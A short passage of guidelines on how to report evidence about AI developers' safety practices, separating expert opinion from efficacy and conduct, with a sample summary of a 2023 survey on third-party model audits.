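- Keep "experts agree that developers should do this" separate from "this works" and "developers do this", and name the evidence for each.
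- When comparing opinions with conduct, say whether the evidence is a promise, a written policy, a legal duty or something that outsiders have checked.
- Use "best practice" only after explaining what evidence, beyond the ratings, supports the term.

Under these rules, a summary of the 2023 survey result on third-party audits might read: "Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 50 of 51 respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. About half the respondents worked at such labs. The researchers did not define 'powerful', and did not ask whether audits work, what delay respondents would accept, or whether they expected labs to comply."
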